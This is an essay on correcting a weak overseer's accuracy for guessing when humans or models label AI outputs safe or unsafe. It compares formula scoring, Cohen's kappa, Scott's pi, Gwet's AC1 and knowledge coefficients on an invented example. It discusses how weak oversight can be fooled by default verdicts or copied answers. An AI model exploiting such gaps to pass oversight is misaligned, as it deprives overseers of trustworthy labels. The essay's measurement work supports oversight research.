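# Correcting a weak overseer's accuracy for guessing in safety judgements

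## Why an overseer can be right without knowing

Correction for guessing adjusts a test score for answers that a test-taker could have got right without knowing them. Examiners have long faced this problem with multiple-choice tests, and it also arises in AI safety when an overseer, which may be a person or a model, judges an AI system's output by picking one of a few labels. The overseer is weak when the task demands more expertise than the overseer has, as when a layperson must decide whether a chatbot's advice on drug doses is dangerous. A weak overseer will still be right fairly often, since with two labels even random guessing is right about half the time. Nobody can tell from the score alone how many of the right labels came from understanding.

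### Weak overseers and their labels

Much of the research relies on crowd workers, who do short paid tasks on online platforms. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 of them through Prolific and asked them questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers expected untrained people to find these questions hard.

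AI companies hire generalist reviewers through contractors. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on internal guidance for people who rate the answers of Google's Gemini model. Raters had previously been told to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in its subject. Under the new guidance, they could no longer skip it and had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of knowledge. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, which is a fair point but less reassuring when the answers are medical. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* recounts that raters interviewed by the Guardian complained of having to assess medical answers without the qualifications to do so and to unreasonably short deadlines.

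An overseer can also be a language model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes models as widely used in place of human annotators and judges, with no standard procedure for deciding when a model can replace a person. For AI safety, the important case is a model that judges a stronger one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models labelled stronger models' answers as correct or incorrect. In one pairing, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of a set of abstract-reasoning puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers it judged, solved 62.5%.

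Developers use such labels in training and evaluation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns people's ratings of a model's responses into a reward, and training then makes highly rewarded responses more likely, so a wrong label affects the next version of the model. Elasky and colleagues point out that a judge who endorses a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a judge who rejects a right answer only withholds a reward. In evaluation, developers use the labels to estimate how well a system works. Google told Engadget that it uses ratings this way and that they do not directly affect its algorithms.

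Proposals for supervising future systems depend even more on the labels. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system, often by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current protocols assume that a single human can give a clear and correct judgement on each piece.

The judgement normally takes one of two forms. With a binary label, the overseer declares a single item safe or unsafe. Annotators for *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, read a query or response together with a safety rule and decided whether the text broke the rule. With multiple choice, the overseer picks one of m options, sometimes only two, as in the questions Recchia and colleagues set.

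Guessing works differently on a two-option question than on a binary label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Options A and B have no meaning of their own, so a test-writer can put the right answer under A half the time, and a person who always presses A will then be right on half the questions. A test-writer can't shuffle "safe" and "unsafe" this way because their meanings are fixed, so if most of the items are safe, a person who always answers "safe" will be right on most of them.

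### An invented example

Suppose an AI system gives 200 answers, 40 unsafe and 160 safe. The overseer flags 28 of the unsafe answers and 32 of the safe ones. These invented counts stay the same for every scoring method, so any difference between the results comes from the method.

| | Overseer flags as unsafe | Overseer labels as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe by reference label | 28 | 12 | 40 |
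| Safe by reference label | 32 | 128 | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

A reference label is the label that counts as correct when somebody scores the overseer. It usually comes from experts or from the construction of the item. Four quantities follow from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of items that are unsafe by the reference labels: 40/200 = 0.20.
- The hit rate is the share of unsafe items that the overseer flags: 28/40 = 0.70.
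- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe items that the overseer flags: 32/160 = 0.20. (That it equals the prevalence is a coincidence.)
- Raw accuracy is the share of all items on which the overseer's label matches the reference label: (28 + 128)/200 = 156/200 = 0.78.

With p for prevalence, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the connection between them is

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F) = 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.78.

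The overseer judged 200 answers, 160 safe and 40 unsafe, with an accuracy of 0.78. A rule that labels every answer "safe" scores slightly higher, at 160/200 = 0.80, because it is right on all the safe answers. However, the rule misses all the unsafe answers, 70% of which the overseer finds.

The overseer's lower accuracy does not show that it knows nothing or, as a separate matter, that its labels are worthless. How useful the labels are depends on how bad each kind of error is. The overseer makes 44 errors, 12 missed dangers and 32 false alarms, while the rule makes 40, all missed dangers. If a missed danger is k times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer's weighted total is 12k + 32 and the rule's is 40k, so the overseer does better when k exceeds 32/28, or about 1.14. Raw accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which sets k at 1. In most safety work a missed danger is surely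 more than 1.14 times as bad as a false alarm, so the labels are worth having despite their lower accuracy, though a team that must review every flag by hand might disagree.

How much the overseer knows depends on whether its labels vary with the content of the answers, not on costs. The overseer flagged 60 of the 200 answers and caught 28 of the 40 unsafe ones. Flagging 60 at random would have caught about 12, so the overseer has some information that separates unsafe answers from safe ones. The hit rate alone cannot measure how much information it has, because a rule that flags everything has a hit rate of 1.00, and some of the 28 hits may have been luck.

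### What a strategy without knowledge can score

A no-knowledge baseline is the accuracy a strategy reaches without any understanding of the item. Different strategies give different baselines for the same test.

Choosing randomly among m options gives an average accuracy of 1/m. With binary labels, a fair coin scores 0.50 on average, whatever the prevalence. Some raters do choose randomly. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, a contractor who had trained models for several firms described two habits to 404 Media: to "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly", or to choose the worst output on purpose. The second habit would push accuracy below chance, but it requires some knowledge of which output is worst.

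When one class is larger, always choosing the more common label is more accurate on average than flipping a coin. Suppose an overseer flags a share q of the answers without regard to their content. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate then both equal q on average, so the expected accuracy is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p is the share of answers that should be flagged. For p = 0.20, this is 0.80 − 0.60q. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.20 for flagging everything, 0.50 for flipping a coin (q = 0.5), and 0.80 for flagging nothing, as the rubber stamp does. No strategy that ignores content can do better than 0.80 on average on these items.

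The accuracy of always answering "safe" depends a good deal on the prevalence of unsafe answers. With 100 unsafe and 100 safe answers, it would drop to 0.50, while the overseer's accuracy, at the same hit and false-alarm rates, would be 0.75, only three points lower. For much the same reason, Elasky and colleagues chose not to compare their judges by accuracy, which they write "would reward judges that default to one verdict". They instead report a measure that gives the correct and the incorrect class equal weight.

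An overseer can also be right without understanding the question by copying someone who does. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors who help to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for handing the work to an AI. An overseer who copies will be as accurate as the source, which can be a high baseline. The crowd workers whom Recchia and colleagues recruited first answered alone and were right on 0.55 of the questions (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.58), barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. After questioning a language model, they answered again and were right on 0.71. Against a baseline of guessing, those 21 extra points would look like knowledge. But the model had been right on 0.75 of the same questions when the researchers asked it directly, so the participants would have done better by simply adopting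 its answers.

A longer study by the same team had similar results. After reading the model's answer, 106 freelancers had about twenty minutes to research each of 48 questions online. The two groups scored 0.73 and 0.74, and the model again scored 0.75.

Copying the model's answer can also be the same as always choosing the most common label. If a model solves 62.5% of its puzzles, a judge who accepts every answer will be right on 62.5% of them, even if the judge can't solve any.

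### Agreement and accuracy

All these scores assume that the reference labels are true, which often nobody has established. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that the standard practice is to collect three to five ratings for each item and take the majority's label as correct, although people frequently disagree on whether a chatbot's response is safe. The result is agreement among fallible raters, which becomes accuracy only when someone declares one side to be right.

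In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels for TikTok, an expert labelled 120 items afresh and matched the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them. That figure is the crowd's accuracy if the expert's labels are the reference, and the expert's accuracy if the crowd's labels are. The researchers wanted to justify using the crowd's labels as the reference, but the percentage doesn't show whether the crowd or the expert was wrong on the other 14 items.

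*BabelSafe* raises the same difficulty when human annotators are compared with a model. A language model produced the benchmark's safety labels, and individual annotators matched them 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% of the time on AI responses, which were deliberately placed near the policy's boundary. The mismatches could be due to errors by the annotators or errors in the labels. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement.

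High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, either. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes five reviewers who agree consistently but are all wrong because they share one misunderstanding. In the invented example, two overseers who both label everything "safe" would agree on all 200 answers and miss all 40 dangers. Good raters, however, may agree less often than each of them is right. If two overseers are each right on 90% of binary items and err independently, they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%.

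Bringing in experts does not always help. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on the safety of AI in mental health, traces the experts' disagreements to different clinical philosophies, which averaging their scores cannot reconcile. A reference label on an item they disagree about reflects a choice of one philosophy over another. In an invented example, we can at least stipulate that the reference labels are true, so any remaining doubt is about the overseer.

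### Four ways to score the overseer

Even when the reference labels are true, there is no agreed way to infer from an accuracy of 0.78 how much an overseer knows. The simplest method assumes that anyone who does not know the answer picks at random, and corrects for a fixed guessing rate. This correction reduced ChatGPT's accuracy on true-or-false scientific claims from about 80% to 60% in HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026). Kappa, a coefficient of agreement, instead uses a chance rate estimated from how often the overseer and the reference use each label. Signal detection theory, a model of decisions under uncertainty, replaces the single score with two, which measure how well the overseer tells unsafe answers from safe ones and how much evidence of danger the overseer needs before flagging an answer. Others would leave the figures uncorrected and report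 the error rates on unsafe and safe answers side by side, since every correction depends on assumptions about how people guess.

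## The case for subtracting a fixed guessing rate

Psychometricians, who study how to measure knowledge and ability, have the oldest answer to this problem. They treat only accuracy above 1/m as evidence of knowledge, since random choice among m options is right 1/m of the time on average.

### From accuracy to a share of items known

The correction follows from a simple picture of the overseer, the knowledge-or-guess model. On each item, the overseer either knows the right label for certain or has no information and picks one of the m options at random. An overseer who knows a share k of the items will be right on all of those and, on average, on 1/m of the rest. The expected accuracy p is then

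p = k + (1 − k)/m.

Subtracting 1/m from both sides gives p − 1/m = k(1 − 1/m), and so

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

The numerator is the overseer's accuracy minus a random guesser's, and the denominator is the largest value that difference can take. With two options, the formula simplifies to k = 2p − 1.

An overseer who gets 75% of binary labels right therefore has k = 0.50. Out of 100 items, the overseer would have known 50 and guessed on the other 50, getting half of those right. In the running example, an accuracy of 78% gives k = 0.56. Under the model, the overseer knew the right label for 112 of the 200 answers and guessed on the other 88, with 44 correct guesses and 44 errors. The crowd workers whom Recchia and colleagues tested had a much lower k. Working alone, they answered 55% of their two-option questions correctly, which gives k = 0.10.

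With four options there is less to subtract, but the correction can still change the impression a score gives. GPQA is a benchmark of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that searching the web would not help much. According to Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, highly skilled people from outside the relevant field were right on only 34% of the questions, although they spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. The correction gives

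k = (0.34 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.12.

Although the non-experts answered the questions themselves rather than judging an AI's answers, they are a reasonable stand-in for a clever, diligent overseer trained in the wrong subject. Their score of 34% suggests that such an overseer can handle a third of the questions, but the corrected figure is about one in eight. Experts in the field answered 65% correctly, which gives a corrected score of 0.53.

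### Right minus a fraction of wrong

Examiners usually write the correction differently. They take the number of right answers, R, and subtract the number of wrong answers, W, divided by m − 1. A random guesser is wrong m − 1 times for every time the guesser is right, so W wrong answers suggest about W/(m − 1) lucky ones. If the overseer has labelled all N items, then R = pN and W = (1 − p)N, and dividing the examiners' score by N gives

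(R − W/(m − 1)) / N = p − (1 − p)/(m − 1) = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m) = k.

The two methods are therefore the same. In the running example, 156 right minus 44 wrong leaves 112, and 112/200 is again 0.56.

The examiners' version can also handle blanks. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988), a teaching review for the US National Council on Measurement in Education, gives the example of a 50-question test with five options per question. A student who gets 25 questions right, gets 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. The three-point deduction corresponds to guessing on 15 questions and getting three right by luck. An overseer who may answer "can't tell" could be scored the same way, with each "can't tell" counted as a blank.

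*A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, a thesis on the rule's justification, dates its use to the early 1900s. According to Frary, critics of multiple-choice tests complained that students scored higher on them than on comparable short-answer tests, and examiners wanted a way to lower the scores. The rule did that, and people called it the correction for guessing. Frary thinks this name is badly wrong and prefers "formula scoring". The corrected score does not estimate what a student would have scored without guessing, because a student who can rule out some of the options still gains, on average, from guessing among the others.

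Frederic Lord, a psychometrician who did much of the theoretical work on the rule, was more critical of the model behind it. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) called the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". He still defended formula scoring, but on a different assumption. According to the thesis, the version he published in 1975 assumes that students who know they will lose points for wrong answers leave a question blank only if they would otherwise have guessed completely at random. If that is true, the blanks keep some luck out of the scores, and formula scores are more reliable than a count of right answers.

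Lord (1964), in *The Effect of Random Guessing on Test Validity*, reported how much validity tests would have lost if students had been forced to answer at random the questions they preferred to skip. Validity here means how well the scores track what the test is supposed to measure. Earlier, Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, had derived formulas for a restricted case. He found that the loss in validity from giving up formula scoring was generally small when expressed as a correlation. The same loss could look larger in terms of test length, since an examiner who kept formula scoring could sometimes use a noticeably shorter test without losing validity.

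Lord's defence does not help with most overseers, because they have to label everything. Google's raters, for instance, may no longer skip a prompt just because they lack the expertise. Without blanks, the rule only rescales accuracy, and any luck in the labels stays in the score.

The correction can still be reasonably defended without assuming that the knowledge-or-guess model is literally true. A corrected score of 0.56 means the overseer did as well as someone who knew 56% of the items and guessed uniformly on the rest. This is a useful benchmark even if the overseer's state of mind was more complicated. The stronger claim that the overseer actually knew 56% of the items does require the model to be true.

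Frary would be wary even of the weaker reading if it led people to treat the score as an absolute measure of knowledge. Suppose a student correctly spells 85 of 100 words drawn at random from a list of 1,000. A teacher can reasonably infer that the student can spell about 850 words on the list. If the teacher turns the test into multiple choice, the score will probably rise, partly through luck and partly because the student can recognise spellings he or she could not produce. Frary argues that nobody can say how much it will rise without an experiment, whether or not the teacher applies the formula.

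I think this worry has less force for overseers than for students. A multiple-choice spelling test is meant to measure how well students spell when they write, and nobody gives a writer four options. An overseer's job is to look at an answer and choose between "safe" and "unsafe", so recognition is the skill that matters. Frary also considers formula scoring generally inappropriate for ordinary classroom tests, where most students know something about most questions, but lists difficult tests with low pass marks among its few good uses, because many of the people who take them have no basis for answering many of the questions. Weak oversight is a lot like these difficult tests.

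### What the correction changes

The correction is linear. Multiplying out the formula gives

k = (m/(m − 1)) × p − 1/(m − 1),

so every accuracy on a given format is multiplied by the same number and then reduced by the same amount. If one overseer is more accurate than another, its corrected score is also higher. The significance of the difference does not change either. Suppose that a second overseer labels a separate set of 200 binary items with an accuracy of 0.70. The first overseer's lead is 0.08 with a standard error of about 0.044. After the correction both numbers double, to 0.16 and about 0.087, and the lead is still about 1.8 standard errors.

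The correction therefore cannot improve a ranking when everybody answers every question on a single format. *Correcting for Guessing Increases Validity in Multiple-Choice Examinations* (Jones, Pinckard and colleagues, 2006) applied a correction retrospectively to dental students' examinations and, as its title indicates, found that validity increased. Its formula also gave points for unanswered questions. If validity means a correlation with some other measure of knowledge, any increase must come from blanks or from a mixture of formats, because a linear change of scale does not affect a correlation. Frary's summary of the wider research reports that studies have not consistently shown formula scoring to be better or worse, and that the effects are generally very small. Rankings may barely change even with blanks and penalties. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared 31 language models and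 found that negative marking, which let models abstain, ranked them in much the same order as plain accuracy did.

The correction is most useful for comparing results across formats. An accuracy of 60% gives k = 0.20 on binary items but 0.47 on four-option items, where an overseer needs only 40% to reach 0.20. A team that compared raw accuracy would wrongly conclude that an overseer with 60% on a binary test had done better than one with 50% on a four-option test, whose corrected score is 0.33.

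*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests language models on microeconomics, uses the correction because the number of options varies between the skills it covers. It reports a normalised accuracy, in which a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer on a question with m options loses 1/(m − 1) of a point. This applies the examiners' old rule to each question and averages the results. Under the knowledge-or-guess model, the expected score on each question is k whatever the value of m, so questions with different numbers of options can be averaged together.

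The correction also changes the ratios between scores. If training raises an overseer's accuracy on binary items from 60% to 70%, raw accuracy grows by a sixth, but the corrected score k doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4. A ratio makes sense only if zero means none of the thing being measured. Zero accuracy on a binary test does not mean zero knowledge, because an overseer would need to know a great deal to get every item wrong. On GPQA, the experts' raw accuracy was 1.9 times that of the non-experts, and their corrected score was 4.4 times as high.

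One of Raman and colleagues' experiments shows how much correcting for guessing can matter. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, how much labour or capital a firm should use to maximise its profit. The model was right 33.2% of the time when it saw the options before reasoning, and 27.1% of the time when it saw them only after reasoning. Its raw accuracy fell by less than a fifth. If all the questions had four options, as the printed example does, its corrected score fell by about three quarters, from 0.11 to 0.03.

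The same experiment shows why a score corrected for guessing may not measure what a model knows. In every correct GPT-4o answer that the researchers spot-checked, the model had put each option into the profit function and chosen the best result, without solving the problem from first principles. The correction subtracts an allowance for luck, but not for anything else that makes right answers more common, including shortcuts the examiner did not want to reward.

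### The cost in precision

Corrected scores have wider margins of error. With n independent items, the standard error of the accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing by 1 − 1/m gives the standard error of k:

SE(k) = √(p(1 − p)/n) / (1 − 1/m).

For binary items, correcting for guessing doubles the standard error. An overseer who is right on 60 of 100 binary items has an accuracy of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.049, so k, the estimated share of items the overseer knows, is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.098. The 95% interval for k runs from about 0.01 to 0.39, which is compatible with the overseer knowing almost none of the items or more than a third of them.

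The correction loses no information here. The interval for raw accuracy, from 0.50 to 0.70, was just as uninformative, but it looks narrower on a scale that starts at zero. In the running example, with 200 items, the interval for k is about 0.45 to 0.67. For Recchia and colleagues' crowd workers, the published interval of 0.51 to 0.58 becomes 0.02 to 0.16, so the workers probably knew something, though not much.

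Much of the uncertainty comes from luck in guessing. *Effect of Chance Success Due To Guessing on Error of Measurement* notes that guessing would be harmless if everyone gained the same number of points from it. In practice, the number of lucky guesses varies from person to person, following a binomial distribution, and this variation limits how reliable a test can be. The correction subtracts the average gain because nobody can observe the actual one. Frary complains that many people believe formula scoring removes the benefit of a lucky streak, when it "does nothing of the kind".

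Under the knowledge-or-guess model, we can work out how much of the error is due to luck. The variance of the corrected score is

k(1 − k)/n + (1 − k)/(n(m − 1)).

The first term comes from the choice of items, since another sample might have contained more items that the overseer knew. The second comes from luck on the items that the overseer guessed. In the running example the terms are 0.0012 and 0.0022, so luck in guessing accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance.

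The second term shrinks as m grows, so there is reason to offer more options where the task allows it. At k = 0.20, an overseer would be right on 60% of binary items or 40% of four-option items. With 100 items, the margin of error around k is about ±0.19 for the binary test and ±0.13 for the four-option test. A binary test would need 225 items to match the precision of 100 four-option items. But the extra options must be plausible, or an overseer will rule them out without knowing the answer.

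Some corrected scores will be negative, and a team should report them as they are, even though nobody can know a negative share of the items. An overseer who guesses on 100 binary items has a true k of zero, and the score has a standard error of 0.10, so nearly half of such overseers will score below zero by chance. If the team reported those scores as zero, it would remove the errors below zero but keep the ones above, and the average score across many pure guessers would be about 0.04 instead of zero.

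A score well below zero can also be informative. An overseer who is right on only 40 of 100 binary items has k = −0.20, with an interval from about −0.39 to −0.01. The overseer may have been unlucky, mixed up the labels, or held a false belief about the subject. The choice of test items can also push a score below zero. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions, contains only questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered incorrectly. A new test-taker who guesses will still average 25% on it, but the original non-experts' accuracy on the subset is biased downwards because their answers were used to select the questions. A corrected score for them would therefore be a poor measure of their knowledge.

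### When guesses are not uniform

One objection to a fixed rate is that people who don't know an answer rarely choose uniformly. They favour certain positions or the label that seems less likely to cause trouble. Language models have similar habits. In one variant of their test, Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option was correct. Anthropic's models rarely chose it, while OpenAI's non-reasoning models chose it too often.

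Defenders can reply that guesses can be uneven as long as the right answers are spread evenly across the options. When a test-writer shuffles the m options, a guesser averages 1/m even if they pick some positions more often than others. Raman and colleagues took a similar precaution with their replacement option, making it the right answer in 1/n of the questions with n options so that a model that always chose it would do no better than a random guesser.

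Defenders also favor a fixed rate because it depends only on the format. Two overseers with the same accuracy on the same items get the same corrected score, regardless of how often they use each label. If the scorer instead estimated the guessing rate from an overseer's own labels, using one label more often could change the deduction. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient applies the same fixed rate to agreement between two raters.

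This is a good reply for shuffled options, but it does not cover labels with fixed meanings, such as "safe" and "unsafe". In the running example, labelling everything "safe" gives an accuracy of 0.80 and a corrected score of 0.60, which is higher than the overseer's 0.56 even though this rule involves no examination of the cases. The deduction stays fixed, as expected, but the rule's accuracy is well above 0.50 before the correction.

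The counts allow a partial check. If the overseer knows the same share of safe and unsafe answers and guesses uniformly on the rest, its accuracy should be about the same on both. The rule fails this check completely, but the overseer's accuracies of 0.80 on safe answers and 0.70 on unsafe ones differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, so the counts do not rule out uniform guessing.

They do not establish it either. Suppose the overseer knew half of the answers in each class and, when guessing, flagged 40% of the time. Of the 40 unsafe answers, it would have known 20 and flagged 8 of the rest, for 28 hits. Of the 160 safe answers, it would have known 80 and flagged 32 of the rest, for 32 false alarms. These counts match the table, but the overseer would have known 50% of the answers, not the estimated 56%. Its mild preference for guessing "safe" would have inflated the estimate because most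 of the answers were safe.

A team that can choose its test items can avoid the problem by including equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers. On such a set, the accuracy of the overseer just described is 0.75, which corrects to the right figure of 0.50, and the rule's corrected score would be zero. When a team has to score labels from ordinary use, it cannot choose the proportion of unsafe answers, and a guessing rate of one half may be far from correct.

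## The case for kappa and chance estimated from label use

A team that cannot choose its test items can estimate the guessing rate from the labels. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed this in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into categories. His coefficient, kappa, became a standard correction for chance agreement. Researchers who score an overseer with kappa treat the reference as the second rater.

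### Why label use matters

Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), give two reasons why raw agreement is hard to compare between studies. Raters agree more often by luck when there are fewer categories, and also when one category is much more common than the others. A fixed guessing rate allows for the first effect but not the second. In an example they borrow, 95% of the utterances in a set of dialogues are statements and 5% are requests. Two people who labelled utterances at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. An observed agreement of 90% is therefore slightly worse than luck, although the fixed-rate correction would give it a respectable score of 0.80.

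Cohen's remedy is to work out how often the raters would agree if each kept using the labels as often as before but their choices had nothing to do with each other. In the running example, the overseer flags 30% of the answers and the reference labels make 20% unsafe. Unrelated choices would match on "unsafe" for 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 of the answers and on "safe" for 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. Chance agreement, written pe, is the sum, 0.62, and

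kappa = (observed agreement − pe) / (1 − pe) = (0.78 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.42.

We can also calculate kappa by shuffling the overseer's flags. If we scattered its 60 flags at random over the 200 answers, about 12 would land on unsafe answers and 48 on safe ones. The shuffled overseer would also correctly leave 112 safe answers unflagged, so it would be right on about 124 answers. The real overseer was right on 156, which is 32 more. A perfect overseer would be right on 76 more, and 32/76 is again 0.42.

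The rule that labels everything "safe" has a chance agreement of 0 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.80 = 0.80, the same as its accuracy, so its kappa is exactly zero. Any overseer that ignores content has a kappa of about zero, because shuffling its labels doesn't change its accuracy on average. Kappa ranks the overseer above the rule, 0.42 to 0, whereas the fixed-rate correction ranked the rule higher, 0.60 to 0.56.

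The method's weakness is that Cohen's chance term is calculated from all the overseer's labels, including those it got right through knowledge. An overseer who knew the correct label for every answer would flag 20% of them, and the formula would give a chance agreement of 0.68 even though the overseer never guessed. This would not affect kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement whatever the chance term. For an overseer who knows half the answers, the chance term does affect kappa, and it is based on a flagging rate that mixes knowledge with guesses.

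### Other ways to estimate chance

William Scott had proposed a similar coefficient, pi, in 1955. He assumed that random labels would follow the actual distribution of the categories, which he estimated by pooling both raters' labels. In the running example, the pooled share of "unsafe" is (0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.25. Chance agreement is then 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, and pi is 0.155/0.375 = 0.41.

Pi is never higher than kappa. With two labels, Scott's chance term exceeds Cohen's by half the squared difference between the raters' flagging rates, here 0.10²/2 = 0.005. Pooling the raters' label rates, as pi does, makes more sense for two annotators of equal standing than for an overseer and a reference, because the reference labels already give the true distribution and the overseer's errors can only distort it.

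Kilem Gwet's AC1, from 2008, differs from kappa in that its estimate of chance agreement falls as the labels become more lopsided. Gwet reasoned that two raters can agree by chance only on items that at least one of them labels at random, and he estimated how common such items are from how evenly the raters use the labels. With two labels and a pooled share q of one of them, he estimated the probability of random labelling as 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when the labels are equally common and 0 when all raters use the same one. Random labels match half the time, so chance agreement is 2q(1 − q). For q = 0.25, this is 0.375, and with observed agreement of 0.78, AC1 is (0.78 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.65.

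As one label becomes more common, chance agreement rises for kappa and pi but falls for AC1. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which Artstein and Poesio call S, fixes it at 1/m for m labels.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement for the overseer | Overseer (accuracy 0.78) | "Always safe" rule (accuracy 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan–Prediger | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
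| Scott's pi | 0.625 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

AC1 gives the rule a higher score than the overseer, by a wider margin than Brennan–Prediger does. It may suit studies of whether two raters produce similar labels, but it is hard to defend as a measure of what an overseer knows, because it gives 0.76 to a rule that assigns labels without using the answers.

Artstein and Poesio also object, as Scott did, that adding categories nobody uses raises the fixed-rate coefficient. If the team in the running example offered a third label, "cannot be determined", and neither the overseer nor the reference ever chose it, the fixed rate would drop from 1/2 to 1/3. The coefficient would rise from 0.56 to 0.67, although no labels had changed. Kappa would stay at 0.42, because an unused label adds nothing to chance agreement. Brennan and Prediger had argued that uniform choice is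 the best model of chance when nobody knows the distribution in advance. Artstein and Poesio reply that a researcher can still estimate it afterwards.

### The guessing model behind the coefficients

Moss (2023), in *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients*, makes the choice between these chance terms a question of fact rather than taste. The paper models how raters arrive at their labels and works out what each coefficient would measure under that model.

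Moss's model extends the knowledge-or-guess model to any number of raters. Each item has a true label x*, and the true labels follow a distribution t. Rater r knows the true label with probability s_r. Otherwise the rater draws a label from a personal guessing distribution q_r, which need not be uniform. The probability that rater r gives the label x is

s_r × 1[x = x*] + (1 − s_r) × q_r(x),

where 1[x = x*] equals 1 if x is the true label and 0 if it is not. Given the true label and the raters' skills, the raters choose independently, so the probability of a whole set of labels is the product of these terms. The knowledge coefficient ν is the probability that two randomly chosen raters both know the label of an item, or "agree knowledgeably" in Moss's phrase.

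With two raters, every item on which they do not both know the answer involves at least one guess. If a is the probability that their labels match on such an item, then

observed agreement = ν + (1 − ν) × a.

Solving for ν gives (observed agreement − a)/(1 − a), which has the same form as every coefficient in the table. The coefficients differ only in the value they use for a.

If all guesses are uniform over m labels, a guess matches the other rater's label with probability 1/m, whether that rater knew the answer or also guessed. Then a = 1/m, and ν equals the Brennan–Prediger coefficient.

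If raters who don't know the answer guess each label at its true frequency t, saying "unsafe" as often as answers really are unsafe, a guess matches the other label with probability Σt², the sum of the squared frequencies. Each rater's overall use of the labels also follows t, since both the known and the guessed labels do. Cohen's chance term is therefore also Σt², and ν equals both Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi.

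Karl Christoph Klauer and William Batchelder had proved both results in 1996 for two equally skilled raters. Moss extended them to any number of raters, who may differ in skill and may find some items harder than others. The extension still requires that skill not depend on the true label. Moss gives psychiatric diagnosis as a counterexample, because Down syndrome is easier to recognise than ADHD. The same problem could arise if an overseer recognised dangerous advice more easily than harmless advice.

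The counts in the running example are evidence against kappa's condition. An overseer who guessed according to the true frequencies would make as many false alarms as misses on average, because its flagging rate would match the prevalence. This overseer made 32 false alarms and 12 misses. If each of the 44 errors had been equally likely to be a false alarm or a miss, that split would be about three standard deviations from the expected 22 of each. The assumption of uniform guesses passed the rougher check in the previous section. This does not prove that the guesses were uniform, but it makes 0.56 easier to defend than 0.42 as an estimate of the share of answers the overseer knew.

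A trusted reference allows a better estimate than either. Moss shows that when the raters' skills are uncorrelated, ν equals the observed agreement minus Cohen's chance agreement, divided by 1 − Σt², whatever the guessing distributions. A perfect reference knows every label, so its skill never varies and cannot correlate with the overseer's. It also supplies t, the hardest quantity to obtain in an ordinary agreement study. In the running example,

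ν = (0.78 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.20² − 0.80²) = 0.16/0.32 = 0.50.

This is also the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, 0.70 − 0.20. It corresponds to the overseer in the previous section who knew half of the answers in each class and flagged 40% of the rest. Kappa has the same numerator but divides by 0.38 rather than 0.32, because the overseer flags more answers than are unsafe. The two denominators would be equal if the overseer flagged 20% of the answers.

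### One rater's knowledge or two raters'

The knowledge coefficient describes a pair of raters, so its meaning depends on who the second rater is. If the second rater is a perfect reference, it knows every item. The probability that both raters know an item is then the probability that the overseer does, so ν is the share of items the overseer knows. In this case the Brennan–Prediger coefficient is the same as the fixed-rate correction.

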